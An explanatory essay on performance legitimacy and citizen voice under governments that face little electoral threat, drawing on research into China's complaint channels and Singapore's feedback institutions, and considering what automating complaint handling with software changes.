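# Performance legitimacy and citizen voice when administration is automated

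## What is performance legitimacy, and where does citizen voice fit in?

Performance legitimacy is acceptance of a government's right to rule because of the results it delivers, such as economic growth, public order and good services. Political scientists use the term mostly for governments that give citizens little or no power to choose or remove them. Such governments still make an effort to hear from the public through complaint hotlines, petition offices, town halls and feedback units. They increasingly use software to sort what people submit, write replies and sometimes settle the matter.

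Legitimacy is a matter of belief. Elizabeth Perry, in *Is the Chinese Communist Regime Legitimate?*, describes it as a "right to rule" in the eyes of the people, who feel morally obliged to go along with a regime even when they dislike its policies or leaders. The sociologist Max Weber traced that belief to three sources: custom, devotion to an exceptional leader, and impersonal laws and procedures. Weber did not include good results, and scholars still disagree about whether they should count as a source of legitimacy.

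### Rule by results

The political scientist Samuel Huntington gave the best-known account of performance legitimacy while trying to explain why at least 30 countries became democracies between 1974 and 1990. *Democracy's Third Wave* (Huntington, 1991) lists five causes, two of which concern performance. The first is that many authoritarian governments lost their claim to rule when the economy, or sometimes the army, failed, because most people had come to accept democratic values and these governments had little to offer except results.

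When democracies perform badly, voters blame the politicians in office and replace them, which helps to renew the system. Spain was one of Huntington's examples. Unemployment rose from an average of 3 percent in the last Franco years to 20 percent in the early years of democracy, and economic growth fell from about 7 percent a year to under 2. Yet in polls that Huntington cites in *The Third Wave*, the share of respondents who thought democracy was the best system for Spain fell only from 77 percent in 1978 to 69 percent in 1980, then rose to 85 percent in 1983, the year after voters threw out the governing party.

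The second cause is success. The growth of the 1960s raised living standards, spread education and enlarged the urban middle class in many countries, and these changes prepared the ground for democracy. Huntington thought that by the late 1980s Singapore, Taiwan and South Korea all had the economic basis for it. Taiwan and South Korea were moving towards democracy, but Singapore was not, and he called it an anomaly among wealthy countries. A government that relies on results for its legitimacy is therefore in trouble if it fails and, more slowly, if it succeeds. *The Third Wave* calls this the "performance dilemma".

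The failure half of the dilemma is easier to defend than the success half. In *Authoritarian Resilience*, the China specialist Andrew Nathan admitted that he, like many others, had expected the Chinese regime to fall to the third wave of democratisation, but it consolidated itself instead. Nathan kept the dilemma but came to explain it through culture, based on surveys in 14 Asian countries between 2001 and 2016 described in Democracy Digest (2020). According to The Strategist's *The dictator's two dilemmas*, people with traditional values in nearly all of those countries tended to see whatever regime they lived under as more legitimate. The policies that produce good results also modernise a society, which erodes those values. This mechanism is plausible, but it has no set timescale, and a government can prosper for decades while it operates.

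Democracies don't rely on procedure alone either. Francis Fukuyama, Chris Dann and Beatriz Magaloni used ten data sources covering 650,000 people and found that satisfaction with democracy is correlated with economic performance. Stanford's democracy centre, CDDRL, summarises their work in *Democracy, Autocracy, and Performance Legitimacy*. Satisfaction differs from support, as the Spanish polls suggest, since a voter can be unhappy with how democracy is working and still want no other system. But the finding does mean that democracies and autocracies differ only in how much they rely on performance.

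The sociologist Dingxin Zhao has done the most to apply the concept to China. Zhao's *Politics of Legitimacy* (2026) distinguishes three pure types: ideological legitimacy, which rests on values the state upholds; procedural legitimacy, which rests on recognised processes such as regular competitive elections; and performance legitimacy, which rests on the state's capacity to provide public goods. Real states mix them. The scheme is useful for its claim, already present in Zhao's 2017 book *合法性的政治*, that each type teaches people to expect something different. Believers in an ideology give the state great capacity, including the capacity to lead the country badly astray. People who accept a procedure will put up with a terrible decision reached through it. People who accept a government for its results behave more like demanding customers.

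*Performance Legitimacy*, an essay in the student magazine The Politic, quotes Zhao's 2009 judgment that rule based on performance is "intrinsically unstable because it carries concrete promises." In Zhao's view, breaking those promises immediately causes a political crisis. The essay also cites a point from the political scientist Yuchao Zhu that bears directly on complaint systems. When a government becomes more open about its work, its mistakes also become easier to see, so each improvement can make it harder to win approval the next time.

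Perry's deeper objection is that approval of leaders and their programmes is support, which need not include any belief in a moral right to rule. Weber wanted to know why some regimes keep their people's acceptance when results are bad, and an account based only on good results cannot explain that. Surveys show very high support for the Chinese government, but Perry doubts that anyone can tell how much of it is legitimacy while people cannot speak freely. The objection is strong, but "performance legitimacy" is still a useful name for what these governments are trying to earn, as long as nobody assumes that a satisfied public would stay loyal through a long slump.

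### Three ways to judge a decision

A second set of terms comes from the study of European democracies. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, Fritz Scharpf (1998) asked what could give people a moral duty to obey collective decisions that go against their own preferences. He found two kinds of answer in Abraham Lincoln's Gettysburg Address. Government "by the people" has input legitimacy because its decisions come from what citizens want. Government "for the people" has output legitimacy because its decisions serve citizens' common interest and solve problems they could not solve alone.

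Vivien Schmidt thought this left out what happens between input and output. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt (2010) added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process inside the "black box" of government is efficient, accountable, transparent and open to consultation with the people it affects. People may therefore accept a decision because of who takes part (input legitimacy), how fairly officials reach it (throughput legitimacy) or what it achieves (output legitimacy).

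A new bus route can have three kinds of legitimacy. It has input legitimacy if residents voted for a council that had promised it. It has throughput legitimacy if the transport department published its passenger figures, heard the shopkeepers who would lose parking spaces and gave reasons for overruling them. It has output legitimacy if the bus gets people to work and to the clinic faster. A route can easily have one kind without another. For example, a department could design an excellent route from ticket data without asking anybody, or a council could keep its election promise by running a route that nobody uses.

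Scharpf's output legitimacy demands more than performance legitimacy. He was writing about democracies, where output legitimacy also requires limits on what a government may do to minorities and individuals, enforced by guaranteed rights, independent courts and accountable office holders. A city that clears a poor neighbourhood overnight to make room for a bus depot fails this test, even though it has delivered a result.

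Consultation mostly counts as throughput, though Schmidt concedes that the boundaries between the categories are blurry. The same submission from a citizens' group might count as input when it expresses the members' demands, as throughput when the group takes part in the decision, and as output if its recommendation becomes policy. Strong results can offset weak participation, and strong participation can offset weak results, but according to Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, good process cannot make up for flaws in either.

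Process does seem to matter to people whose government bases its legitimacy on results. In *Beyond Performance Legitimacy*, Mayling Birney (2017) analysed a 2012 survey of 2,300 people in 80 localities across China, relying more on respondents' experiences than on their satisfaction. More open local elections and channels for participation were associated with greater trust in neighbourhood leaders. Exposure to corruption, which 23 percent reported, was associated with lower trust in neighbourhood and provincial leaders and more willingness to protest. Birney found no such effect of procedure on trust in national leaders. Participation was measured only by whether respondents had seen, in the past year, information on how to make a suggestion or contact an official, which doesn't show whether they had used these channels or benefited from them.

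### Exit, voice and the official channels

The term "voice" comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, whose book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes how people respond when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and try to change things, which he called voice. Loyalty is the attachment that keeps them from leaving straight away and gives them a reason to speak up.

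Exit can weaken voice. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad even though lorries offered competition. The customers who cared most about service, and who would have complained loudest, switched to the road. The lost fares put little pressure on the railway because public money covered them. The same can happen to a city's schools or hospitals when wealthier residents go private. Leaving a country is much harder than changing from rail to road, so most people who are unhappy with a state must either complain or put up with it.

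Citizen voice, then, means telling those in power what is wrong or what people want, by complaint, petition, consultation or vote. An official route for it other than the ballot is a consultation channel, and five types recur:

- A feedback unit is an office inside government that gathers opinion through letters, surveys and discussion groups and passes it to ministries.
- A town hall is a meeting at which residents question officials face to face.
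- A hotline takes individual complaints by telephone or app, usually about something close at hand such as a broken lift or a noisy building site.
- A petition office receives grievances in writing or in person, often from people who have got nowhere with the office responsible and want a higher one to step in.
- An online consultation puts a proposal on a website and invites comments before the decision.

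These channels differ in two important ways. Citizens choose the subject when they call a hotline or visit a petition office, while the government chooses it in an online consultation. Only some channels let citizens hear one another. A thousand people who call a hotline about the same landlord may each believe they are alone, whereas twenty people in a town hall find out within minutes that others have the same complaint.

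Governments that worry about collective action notice that second difference. China has a nationwide system of petition offices, known as "letters and visits", yet Birney counted petitioning in person at one of them as a sign of willingness to protest, alongside peaceful demonstrations, because the Party regards formal complaints as a threat to stability. Catherine Owen coined the term "participatory authoritarianism" for this ambivalence. Her study of that name, which draws on more than 100 interviews in Russia and China, describes local officials who bring citizens into policy-making but restrict who may take part, or who invite citizens' views and then undermine or distort them. Rulers consult citizens partly because a government whose legitimacy depends on results needs to find out where it is failing.

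### Answering and being answerable

Suppose residents complain that the new bus does not stop at the clinic, and the transport department adds a stop. The department has been responsive, because it changed what it does based on what citizens told it. It is also accountable if someone outside the department could have demanded an explanation and penalized it had it ignored the complaint.

Many writers treat responsiveness and accountability as one thing. Schmidt's definition of accountability, for instance, requires that policy actors "are responsive and can be held responsible". The two have to be kept separate for the governments in question here, because a government can respond to citizens who have no power to remove it. A ministry may mend every pothole within a week even though no citizen can dismiss the minister. Conversely, an elected council can ignore its residents for four years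 and then lose its seats. Huntington argued that democracy does not mean that problems will be solved, only that rulers can be removed.

In a halfway case, an office is accountable to a superior but not to residents. For example, a mayor can demand explanations from a district office and punish its head for unanswered complaints, but it is the mayor who decides whether the residents' evidence counts.

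### Four degrees of automation

A consultation channel can use software at several points, and lumping these uses together as "AI" causes much confusion. The complaint about the clinic stop shows how much they differ.

| Degree of automation | What the software does | What an official still does |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting submissions | Labels the complaint "transport" and sends it to the right office | Investigates, decides and replies |
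| Drafting replies | Writes an answer to the resident | Decides, then checks and sends the answer |
| Recommending decisions | Proposes to add the stop or to refuse, with reasons | Accepts or overrules the proposal |
| Deciding and acting | Adds the stop or refuses, and informs the resident | Sets the rules beforehand and reviews cases afterwards |

Sorting that also attaches a deadline is automated dispatch. Agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement) belongs in the last row when officials let it decide. Officials hand over more authority in the lower rows of the table, but systems in the top row can also do harm, because a complaint that the software labels "timetable enquiry" will never reach the person who could move the stop. The third row is the hardest to judge from outside, since an official who approves hundreds of recommendations a day may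 be deciding very little.

Governments usually automate to become more efficient, which is a public good. Before the mid-1990s, a Chinese resident often had to visit several government offices to obtain one document. By 2017, according to Zhe Ren (2023) in *The Double-edged Sword of Digital Governance in China*, 94 percent of counties had a service centre that brought departments together, and public satisfaction had risen as the centres spread. But Ren also argues that the focus on efficiency led the government to overlook meaningful interaction with the public. Ren's evidence concerns permits and certificates more than grievances. The loss could well be greater for grievances, because someone with a complaint, unlike someone applying for a passport, may want a chance to argue their case.

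### Why "technocratic state" is too broad

Commentators often call governments of this kind technocratic states, meaning that trained experts run them and justify decisions by evidence and results. The term describes a style of administration but not how the rulers came to hold office, which differs widely among the main cases.

Singapore holds contested elections, which the People's Action Party has won without a break since 1959. Writing in 1990 about East Asian systems in which one party always governs, Huntington placed Singapore closer to the authoritarian end of the range, with Indonesia, than to the democratic end, with Japan. Chinese citizens cannot vote for their national leaders. China holds village and neighbourhood elections, but in Birney's survey only 18.4 percent of rural respondents and 6.9 percent of urban ones said they could take part in nominating candidates. Vietnam,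 like China, is a one-party communist state. The United Arab Emirates is a federation of seven hereditary monarchies. The same complaint software would therefore play a different role in each place, because an ignored Singaporean can at least vote for the opposition, while an ignored resident of Beijing or Dubai cannot.

Do citizens gain or lose the power to change what their government does when software sorts complaints, drafts the replies and makes some of the decisions? Which designs keep a government responsive when its citizens cannot easily remove it?

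## Why do governments that face no electoral threat answer complaints?

Voters cannot punish a Chinese county official for ignoring a letter, yet many officials reply. Political scientists offer four main explanations. Rulers may need information that frightened people keep to themselves, or they may use complainants to monitor lower officials. They may also want to settle grievances before people protest, or to appear consultative. A government can have all of these motives at once, but each would lead it to answer different complaints, so researchers can test the explanations by seeing who gets a reply. Much of this research is on China, where thousands of local governments run similar complaint websites.

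### What rulers stand to gain

On 21 December 1989 Nicolae Ceaușescu, who had ruled Romania for 24 years, spoke to a crowd that Party officials had assembled in Bucharest to cheer him. People jeered instead, and film of the speech shows his astonishment. He was executed four days later.

The economist Ronald Wintrobe (2001) calls this problem the dictator's dilemma. Every dictator is insecure because he doesn't know how much support he has, and he can't count his critics because fear keeps them quiet. Timur Kuran's *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) describes the same problem from the citizens' side. People who dislike their government hide it for as long as the opposition looks weak, which Kuran calls preference falsification. A minor event that makes the opposition look slightly bigger can then bring more people into the open, and a government that seemed unshakeable may fall within days.

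Silence confuses the ruler's opponents too. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a formal model to show that under heavy enough repression, neither side can tell how popular the ruler is, though he still has only unattractive options.

Complaints partly solve this problem, because a person can report a cold radiator without seeming to attack the regime. The political scientist Martin Dimitrov found in Soviet archives that the leadership under Brezhnev followed public opinion mainly through KGB tracking of dissent, opinion polls on general satisfaction, and letters of complaint, which supplied the detail (*The Case of the Soviet Union During the Brezhnev Era*). His *What the Party Wanted to Know* describes how communist Bulgaria used complaints as a "barometer of public opinion". But people write only if they expect something in return, so if rulers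 want information, officials should answer harmless everyday complaints as well as dangerous ones.

Rulers also know too little about their own subordinates. The standard terms for this problem come from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), a study of the United States Congress. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress routinely inspects agencies. In "fire alarm" oversight, it waits for people to complain about an agency and then steps in. Fire alarms take Congress less work because the public does the watching. They also suit politicians who need votes, because they attract headlines while patrols bring little electoral reward, according to Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016).

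Unelected rulers have no electoral use for publicity, but they still need an inexpensive way to supervise local officials. Chen, Pan and Xu (2014), in an early version of *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, list what local officials know and their superiors do not: how good public services are, how close people are to protesting, and whether officials are using money meant for the public to build their own followings. Complaints can reveal some of this. If rulers use complaints for monitoring, we would expect officials to try hardest when their superiors might hear about the case.

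The third motive, heading off protest, is especially strong in China because of a personnel rule called the "one-vote veto" (*yipiao foujue*). Under this rule, a single failure on a key target, such as preventing protest, can block a local leader's promotion, however strong economic growth is. Chen and colleagues point out that even officials with no hope of promotion have reasons to avoid unrest, because it can drive away investment that corrupt officials profit from and creates a lot of work. Officials can therefore be expected to give a better answer to someone who might get others to join in than to someone acting alone.

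The political scientists Baogang He and Mark Warren use the term "authoritarian deliberation" for consultation in which officials invite citizens to discuss a problem, and may adopt their suggestions, while keeping all the power to decide. They do not regard this consultation as merely for show. But a government that wants credit for consulting, and some throughput legitimacy as a result, has a reason to answer citizens politely and in public whether or not it intends to act.

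| Motive for answering | Complaints that should fare best | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Any that tell the government something, however harmless | Officials ignore people who pose no threat |
| Monitoring subordinates | Those that superiors might see | Officials behave the same when superiors are not watching |
| Preventing protest | Those from people who could organise | People acting alone do as well as groups |
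| Looking consultative | Those whose answers the public can read | Complaints change policy and spending |

### One letter to 2,103 counties

The best evidence on threats comes from an experiment by Chen, Pan and Xu (2015), reported in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*. They searched for online message forums run by China's 2,869 county governments, found 2,227, and posted a request on 2,103 of them. The request came from a fictitious man with a very common name who wanted help getting *dibao*, a cash benefit for households with incomes below a local limit. He explained that he and his wife had lost their jobs, his mother was ill and he could hardly afford his son's school fees. His residential committee had told him he was not eligible.

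About a quarter of the counties, chosen at random, received only this request. The others received it with one of three additions:

- **A hint of collective action.** The man wrote that people around him were in difficulty and could not get *dibao* either. If the government could not help, "we'll try to figure out what we can do together about this situation."
- **A threat to go to superiors.** If the county could not deal with the problem, "I'll have to report it to upper-level government officials."
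- **A claim of loyalty.** "I'm a long-standing CCP member, I've always followed the leadership of the Party."

The researchers checked for replies after 10 and 20 working days. They sorted the replies by content and counted one as "direct information" if it explained how to get the benefit.

| Version of the letter | Counties that received it | Replied | Replied publicly | Counties giving direct information |
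|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 519 | 32% | 21% | 91 |
| Hint of collective action | 525 | 42% | 32% | 133 |
| Threat to go to superiors | 531 | 40% | 26% | 121 |
| Claim of Party loyalty | 528 | 36% | 25% | 93 |

Hinting at collective action raised the reply rate by 10 percentage points, and threatening to go to superiors raised it by 8. Both effects are statistically significant, but the difference between them is too small to show which threat works better. The 4-point gain from claiming loyalty could be due to chance. To explain the weak result, Chen and colleagues suggest that a Party member who has to ask for welfare through a public website probably has no useful connections. The claim did help in counties with active forums.

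The first effect is surprisingly large for such a mild threat. Most people who commented on the design beforehand expected it to make no detectable difference. Officials also posted more of their answers to this version publicly, 76 percent compared with 66 percent for the plain request and 64 percent for the threat to go to superiors. Chen and colleagues think a public answer is the easiest way to reach a whole group of unhappy neighbours, whereas an official who fears a superior would rather deal with the complainant quietly.

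These results support both the monitoring and the protest explanations but can't fully separate the two. A county leader may fear a protest mainly because it would ruin his chances of promotion, in which case both threats work through his superiors. Neither explanation easily accounts for the 166 counties that answered the plain request, in which the man threatened nothing.

### Harmless questions get answers too

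For *Constituency Service under Nondemocratic Rule* (2017), Distelhorst and Hou sent 1,225 letters in 2012 and 2013 to the "Mayor's Mailbox", an online contact page that nearly all of China's 336 prefecture-level governments had by 2014. A prefecture is the level above the county and has nearly four million residents on average. The invented writers were unemployed people, a migrant worker, a recent graduate and an entrepreneur, and they asked about poverty relief, the minimum wage, starting a business and business taxes. They received useful information in 43 percent of cases. The graduate who wanted to start a business received it in 45 percent of cases and the migrant worker in 46 percent, though neither seemed likely to organise a protest.

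In similar studies of democracies, between 14 and 78 percent of requests received a useful answer. This comparison somewhat favors China, because a prefecture has a large bureaucracy, while many of the studies of democracies tested individual legislators with few staff. *Street-Level Responsiveness of City Governments in China, Germany, and the United States*, posted on Marginal Revolution (2021), made a fairer comparison by asking mayors' offices in more than 6,000 cities the same question about starting a business. Chinese and German cities answered 36 to 37 percent of the requests and American cities 22 percent. At least for simple questions, elections are evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for a decent reply rate.

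Distelhorst and Hou propose that governments answer harmless letters to keep citizens writing. A citizen weighs the trouble of writing against the chance of getting help. If she writes, the government learns about a failing policy, a bad official or a local dispute. If it ignores her, she lowers her estimate of that chance and may stop writing. The government then loses a source of information, and the loss is greatest where many people need help. Distelhorst and Hou therefore expect service to be best where demand is highest.

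The pattern across prefectures fits this prediction. Helpful replies were more common where there had been more labour protests and where farming made up less of the economy, which meant more people depended on public agencies. A prefecture's revenue made no difference once these factors were controlled for. In a separate sample of 100 letters published by prefectures, 76 were about public goods and services and only 4 reported corruption, although officials had probably screened out the most awkward letters.

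The theory explains less well who wants the information. National leaders may value news of a failing welfare office, but the people who run that office do not. Prefectures and their bureaus answer the letters, and somebody above them has to make them do it, so the information explanation seems to need the monitoring explanation as well. Distelhorst and Hou acknowledge that the link with labour protests could also have another explanation, since officials in places with unrest may be nervous about everyone who writes to them.

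Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) set out to challenge the view that authoritarian governments respond mainly to threats of unrest. Their much larger study, *How institutionalized feedback works*, uses 238,835 messages that citizens sent to the Party secretaries of Chinese cities in 2020 and 2021. The messages came from the Local Leader Message Board, a national platform run by the website of the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper. Users had to label each message as a question, suggestion, request for help, expression of thanks or complaint, and 37 percent chose complaint.

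Complaints were more likely than other messages to get a concrete reply, meaning one that gave information or reported some action. The odds were about 40 percent higher after adjusting for topic, length, city and the leader's background. Wang and colleagues conclude that the government values bad news and that officials want to avoid punishment for mishandling it. Their figures support this only weakly. The negative tone of complaints accounted for 6.7 percent of the advantage and signs of risk to the official for between 1 and 3 percent, which leaves most of the advantage unexplained. One of the risk measures is also crude, because its list of protest-related keywords matched 41 percent of all messages, far more than could plausibly lead to a protest.

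The study shows that people can get better answers by complaining through official channels without threatening to protest. But a complaint on a board that superiors can read is itself a small threat to the official responsible. Results from Wuhan's own complaint website are consistent with this. Complaints there also drew more concrete replies than other messages in 2019, but by a smaller margin than on the national board, and they were no more likely to get a problem solved. Wang and colleagues infer that the national board has more influence over local officials because a central organisation runs it.

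### From replies to policy

Replies would not amount to responsiveness if officials then carried on as before. On the national message board, 97.6 percent of the messages that Wang and colleagues studied received a reply. About 71 percent received a concrete reply and 46 percent received one that reported some action, but only 15 percent of replies showed that the problem had been solved. The true resolution rate for complaints may be higher, because some messages contained no problem to solve, or lower, because the figures rely on officials' own accounts, which nobody checked in person. The gap is still wide enough that a high reply rate is little evidence that people got help, and hollow replies are themselves a serious problem.

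Both field experiments measured only whether officials sent information, because the applicants did not exist and no county or prefecture could have paid them anything. In one typical reply, a county said only that the man's question lacked details such as his address. In another, officials gave him the local income limit for rural families, 2,400 yuan a year, and told him which township office to visit. Chen and colleagues suspect that counties that send replies like the second are also more willing to help, but they did not test this.

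The best evidence that complaints change policy comes from *From Internet to Social Safety Net*, in which Jiang, Meng and Zhang analysed more than 900,000 petitions from the national message board. About 45 percent came from villages, small towns and suburbs, although rural people made up only about a quarter of China's active internet users. The researchers then measured how much space city governments gave to social welfare in their annual work reports, which set out plans for the coming year. When petitions rose by one standard deviation, or about 155 petitions in a typical city, welfare's share of the next report grew by about half a percentage point, a modest increase relative to the average share of 8 percent.

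Petitions about rural people's money problems, such as benefits and compensation for land, had the strongest effect. Cities that received more of them gave rural *dibao* to more people and spent more on it. Jiang and colleagues controlled for street protests and found little sign that welfare policy was driving the petitions instead. Petitions do not arrive at random, so this is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the county experiment. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the board exists only for show.

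One explanation for the board's influence is that local officials do not control it. A county that runs its own forum can hide an embarrassing post, and fewer than 5 percent of the forums in the county experiment published the man's letter immediately. Staff on the national board review messages before publication but have little interest in protecting local leaders. Anyone can read the published messages, including those leaders' superiors. The staff say they block little besides vulgar language and explicit criticism of top leaders.

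These studies all measure how counties and cities treat requests about matters such as benefits, roads, wages and housing. *Dibao* is a national programme, so a city that extends it after a wave of petitions is expanding something the national government already supports. None of the studies tested how national leaders respond when citizens ask them to abandon one of their own policies. Chen and colleagues describe officials in autocracies as ultimately answering to their superiors, and politicians in democracies as answering to voters. A Chinese petitioner can appeal to a county official's superiors, but has nobody to appeal to against the leaders at the top.

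The evidence best fits the monitoring explanation, which accounts for the effect of threatening to go to superiors, the greater influence of the centrally run board and, through the one-vote veto, part of the fear of protest. The need for information explains why anyone at the top wants the system to work. A wish to look consultative may explain why almost every message gets a reply, but it cannot explain the extra welfare spending. It is uncertain how far these conclusions apply outside China, because Singapore's politicians also have votes to win and few states control local officials' careers as tightly as the Chinese Communist Party does.

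### If software does the monitoring

Each motive has different implications for automation. If governments answer complaints mainly to monitor lower officials, software could make those officials more responsive. In the county experiment, a complainant had to threaten to go to superiors to get the 8-point advantage. A system that records every complaint and shows superiors which offices are late puts the same pressure on officials without anyone making a threat. This moves oversight from the "fire-alarm" kind, which depends on citizens alerting superiors, closer to the "police-patrol" kind, in which superiors check routinely. Beijing's citizen hotline works on this principle. The danger is that officials will focus on whatever the system measures, and software can check whether an office replied to a complaint about a leaking roof far more easily than whether the roof was repaired.

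If rulers mainly want information from complaints, software makes each one more valuable, because it can find patterns in a million letters that no clerk would notice. The government would still have to help people enough that they keep writing. It has less reason to do so if it can learn the same things by watching them, and Wang and colleagues warn that better digital surveillance may reduce the motive to respond.

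Software built to prevent protest would look for clusters of similar complaints. It could detect that forty tenants have complained about the same landlord before any of them knows about the others. The government could then remove the threat of protest either by making the landlord repair the building or by keeping the tenants from organising. A tenant with a serious problem that nobody else shares would get the lowest priority.

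The outlook is worst if the government mainly wants to look consultative. Courteous, specific replies used to take officials' time, which somewhat limited how many empty ones a government could send. If a program drafts them, the government could answer every complaint within minutes without changing anything it does.

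## How does Singapore collect feedback, and what has AI changed?

Singapore's leaders, unlike China's, have to win elections, and they set up their main feedback office after a poor result in December 1984. The People's Action Party (PAP) won 77 of the 79 seats in Parliament, but its share of the vote dropped to about 65 percent. *New Modes of Political Participation and Singapore's Nominated Members of Parliament* (Rodan, 2009) puts the swing against the party at 12.9 percentage points. One common explanation for the swing, according to the election history *Parliamentary General Election 1984*, was a scheme that gave graduate women incentives to marry and have children.

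Within hours of the polls closing, Prime Minister Lee Kuan Yew raised the idea of weakening the one-person-one-vote system so that a future electorate could not vote the PAP out. In Rodan's account, the party settled on the subtler strategy of giving people more ways to take part in politics between elections. One of them was the Feedback Unit, which opened in 1985.

### From the Feedback Unit to Forward Singapore

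The unit collected opinions on proposed policies and encouraged departments to respond quickly to suggestions and complaints. In many countries, political parties do this work, according to the reference site Country Studies. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong recalled that the unit's officers used to "hit the streets" to gather views, and that the unit did not set policy (*PM Lawrence Wong at REACH’s 40th Anniversary*, 2025).

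In 2006 the government restructured the unit and renamed it REACH, short for Reaching Everyone for Active Citizenry @ Home. According to REACH's *About us* page, it became the government's platform for online engagement in 2009. REACH now takes comments by email, web form, Telegram and social media, and runs roving booths called Listening Points. Singapore Polytechnic's *REACH launches toolkit to promote diverse dialogue and social consensus* (2025) reports 87 dialogues, 177 Listening Points and 19 online engagements since 2023, which together reached 300,000 people. After an event, organisers usually compile what people said and send it to the relevant agencies, which decide what to do with it.

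Someone with a personal problem is more likely to go to a Meet-the-People Session, which most MPs hold every week, usually in the evening and close to their constituents' homes. For example, a resident may be behind on rent for a public flat or want to appeal a fine. Volunteers take down the details, and the MP writes to the agency responsible. An MP can ask the agency to reconsider but cannot overrule it. Opposition MPs hold these sessions too, so some residents can take a grievance against the government to one of its opponents.

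The government also runs national consultations from time to time, and participation in them has grown. By Wong's count, perhaps several hundred people contributed to the Economic Review Committee of 2001. Our Singapore Conversation (2012 to 2013) reached nearly 50,000, and Forward Singapore, which began in 2022, reached more than 200,000. Much of the discussion takes place in small groups. The first session of Our Singapore Conversation brought together about 60 people, including taxi drivers, students and young men doing national service.

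| Channel | Who chooses the subject | Do participants hear one another? | Who acts on what they say |
|---|---|---|---|
| REACH's web form and email | The citizen | No | The agency to which REACH forwards it |
| Meet-the-People Session | The citizen | Rarely | The agency to which the MP writes |
| Dialogue or town hall | Usually the government | Yes | The agencies that receive the organisers' notes |
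| National exercise | The government sets broad themes | Yes, within each session | Ministers |
| Online consultation on a proposal | The government | No | The agency that made the proposal |

Attendance figures don't show whether contributions made a difference. The organisers of Our Singapore Conversation published the input in an online report, but little is known about what changed as a result, according to *Towards more participatory governance in Singapore*, from the Singapore University of Technology and Design. In the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Our Singapore Conversation* (2013), the academic Kenneth Paul Tan describes joining the exercise's committee partly to study it from the inside, having already argued that the government's rhetoric about engagement went further than its practice.

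Online consultations leave a better public record, though an incomplete one. In early December 2026, REACH's *Public consultation* page listed 315 consultations. Only two of the eight most recent closed ones had a summary of responses. Agencies may still publish the other six summaries, but until they do, someone who commented on the car-permit categories or the genetic information bill cannot see on the page what other people told the government.

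### How an unemployment benefit became policy

The Jobseeker Support Scheme, a product of Forward Singapore, is documented well enough to follow from proposal to policy. For years the government refused to pay unemployment benefits because it feared that people would have less reason to go back to work. Campus.sg's *Understanding Singapore’s Jobseeker Support Scheme* traces the proposal to the 2001 manifesto of the Workers' Party, now the main opposition party, which called for temporary payments to people who had lost their jobs and were looking for new ones.

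The idea also had a supporter closer to the government: Patrick Tay, a PAP politician and a leader of the National Trades Union Congress (NTUC), the union federation affiliated with the party. The OTC Institute quotes him as saying he had called for some form of unemployment support "in and out of Parliament for the past decade". The NTUC and the national employers' federation then set up a taskforce on professionals, managers and executives, which spent a year consulting more than 10,000 workers, union leaders and business leaders. Income support for the unemployed was among its nine recommendations. Unscrambled.sg (2022) reported that the proposal also came up at a Forward Singapore dialogue on 2 November 2022.

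Wong announced the SkillsFuture Jobseeker Support scheme in August 2024. It pays up to S$6,000 over six months to people who lost a job involuntarily, had earned an average of S$5,000 a month or less, and are actively looking for work. The first payment is the largest, at up to S$1,500. The Ministry of Manpower's *SkillsFuture Jobseeker Support scheme to benefit around 60,000 Singapore residents per year* (2024) calls the scheme a "paradigm shift" in the government's approach to unemployment.

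Official accounts differ on what led to the scheme. The ministry lists public feedback from Forward Singapore, the taskforce's recommendations and similar schemes abroad. In *Lower- and Middle-Income involuntarily unemployed can apply for SkillsFuture Jobseeker Support Scheme* (2025), Workforce Singapore, which runs the scheme, credits discussions with the NTUC and the wider labour movement. Wong said only that the government had been receiving "many suggestions" for some time and had needed to find a model that kept the incentive to work. The ministry does not identify any feature of the scheme that came from a dialogue. The public sessions may have shown ministers that the idea was popular, or they may have given the government an occasion to announce something its union allies had already won.

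The scheme's early reach was modest. Between April and August 2025, more than 7,200 people applied and almost 2,900 received the money, according to The Star's *Over 7,200 Singaporeans apply for Jobseeker Support scheme* (2025). The ministry had expected about 60,000 people a year to be eligible, which works out to more than 20,000 over those months. Some of them probably found work before they applied. Even so, the gap is a reason to check how many people a suggestion helps after a government adopts it, since that depends on the eligibility rules.

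### Rodan's criticism and the government's answer

Rodan classes the Feedback Unit and REACH as administrative incorporation, his term for state-run participation that treats political problems as questions of efficient administration. In a set of slides, *Singapore's Evolving Political Economy*, Rodan (2017) sums up the result as "more participation, less contestation". People take part as individuals or as members of groups that the state has defined or approved, and independent organisations lose their role as go-betweens. For example, a worker who has lost her job can say at a dialogue that the payments are too small, but the format does not help her join other workers to demand higher taxes on the rich, or back a party that would introduce them.

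Rodan (2018), in *Participation without Democracy*, compares Singapore with Malaysia and the Philippines and finds that in all three countries wider participation has done more to constrain political competition than to enhance it. New Mandala's review of the book describes Singapore's national conversations as having largely pre-set agendas and no guaranteed influence. Rodan (2021), in *Consultation as Non-Democratic Participation*, adds that consultative institutions have contained democratic forces in the region mainly by dividing the people who want reform.

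His most detailed example is the Nominated Member of Parliament, a post that the PAP created in 1990 for people who belong to no party. The president appoints these members on the advice of a parliamentary committee. They can speak on anything but cannot vote on budgets, constitutional changes or motions of no confidence. Deputy Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong hoped they would help stop support for opposition candidates from growing. Tan Cheng Bock, a PAP MP who had chaired the Feedback Unit for its first four years, was one of the scheme's firmest critics. He voted against it in every Parliament until he retired, mainly because nominated members answer to no constituency. He evidently saw no conflict between wanting more citizen voice and insisting that MPs answer to voters.

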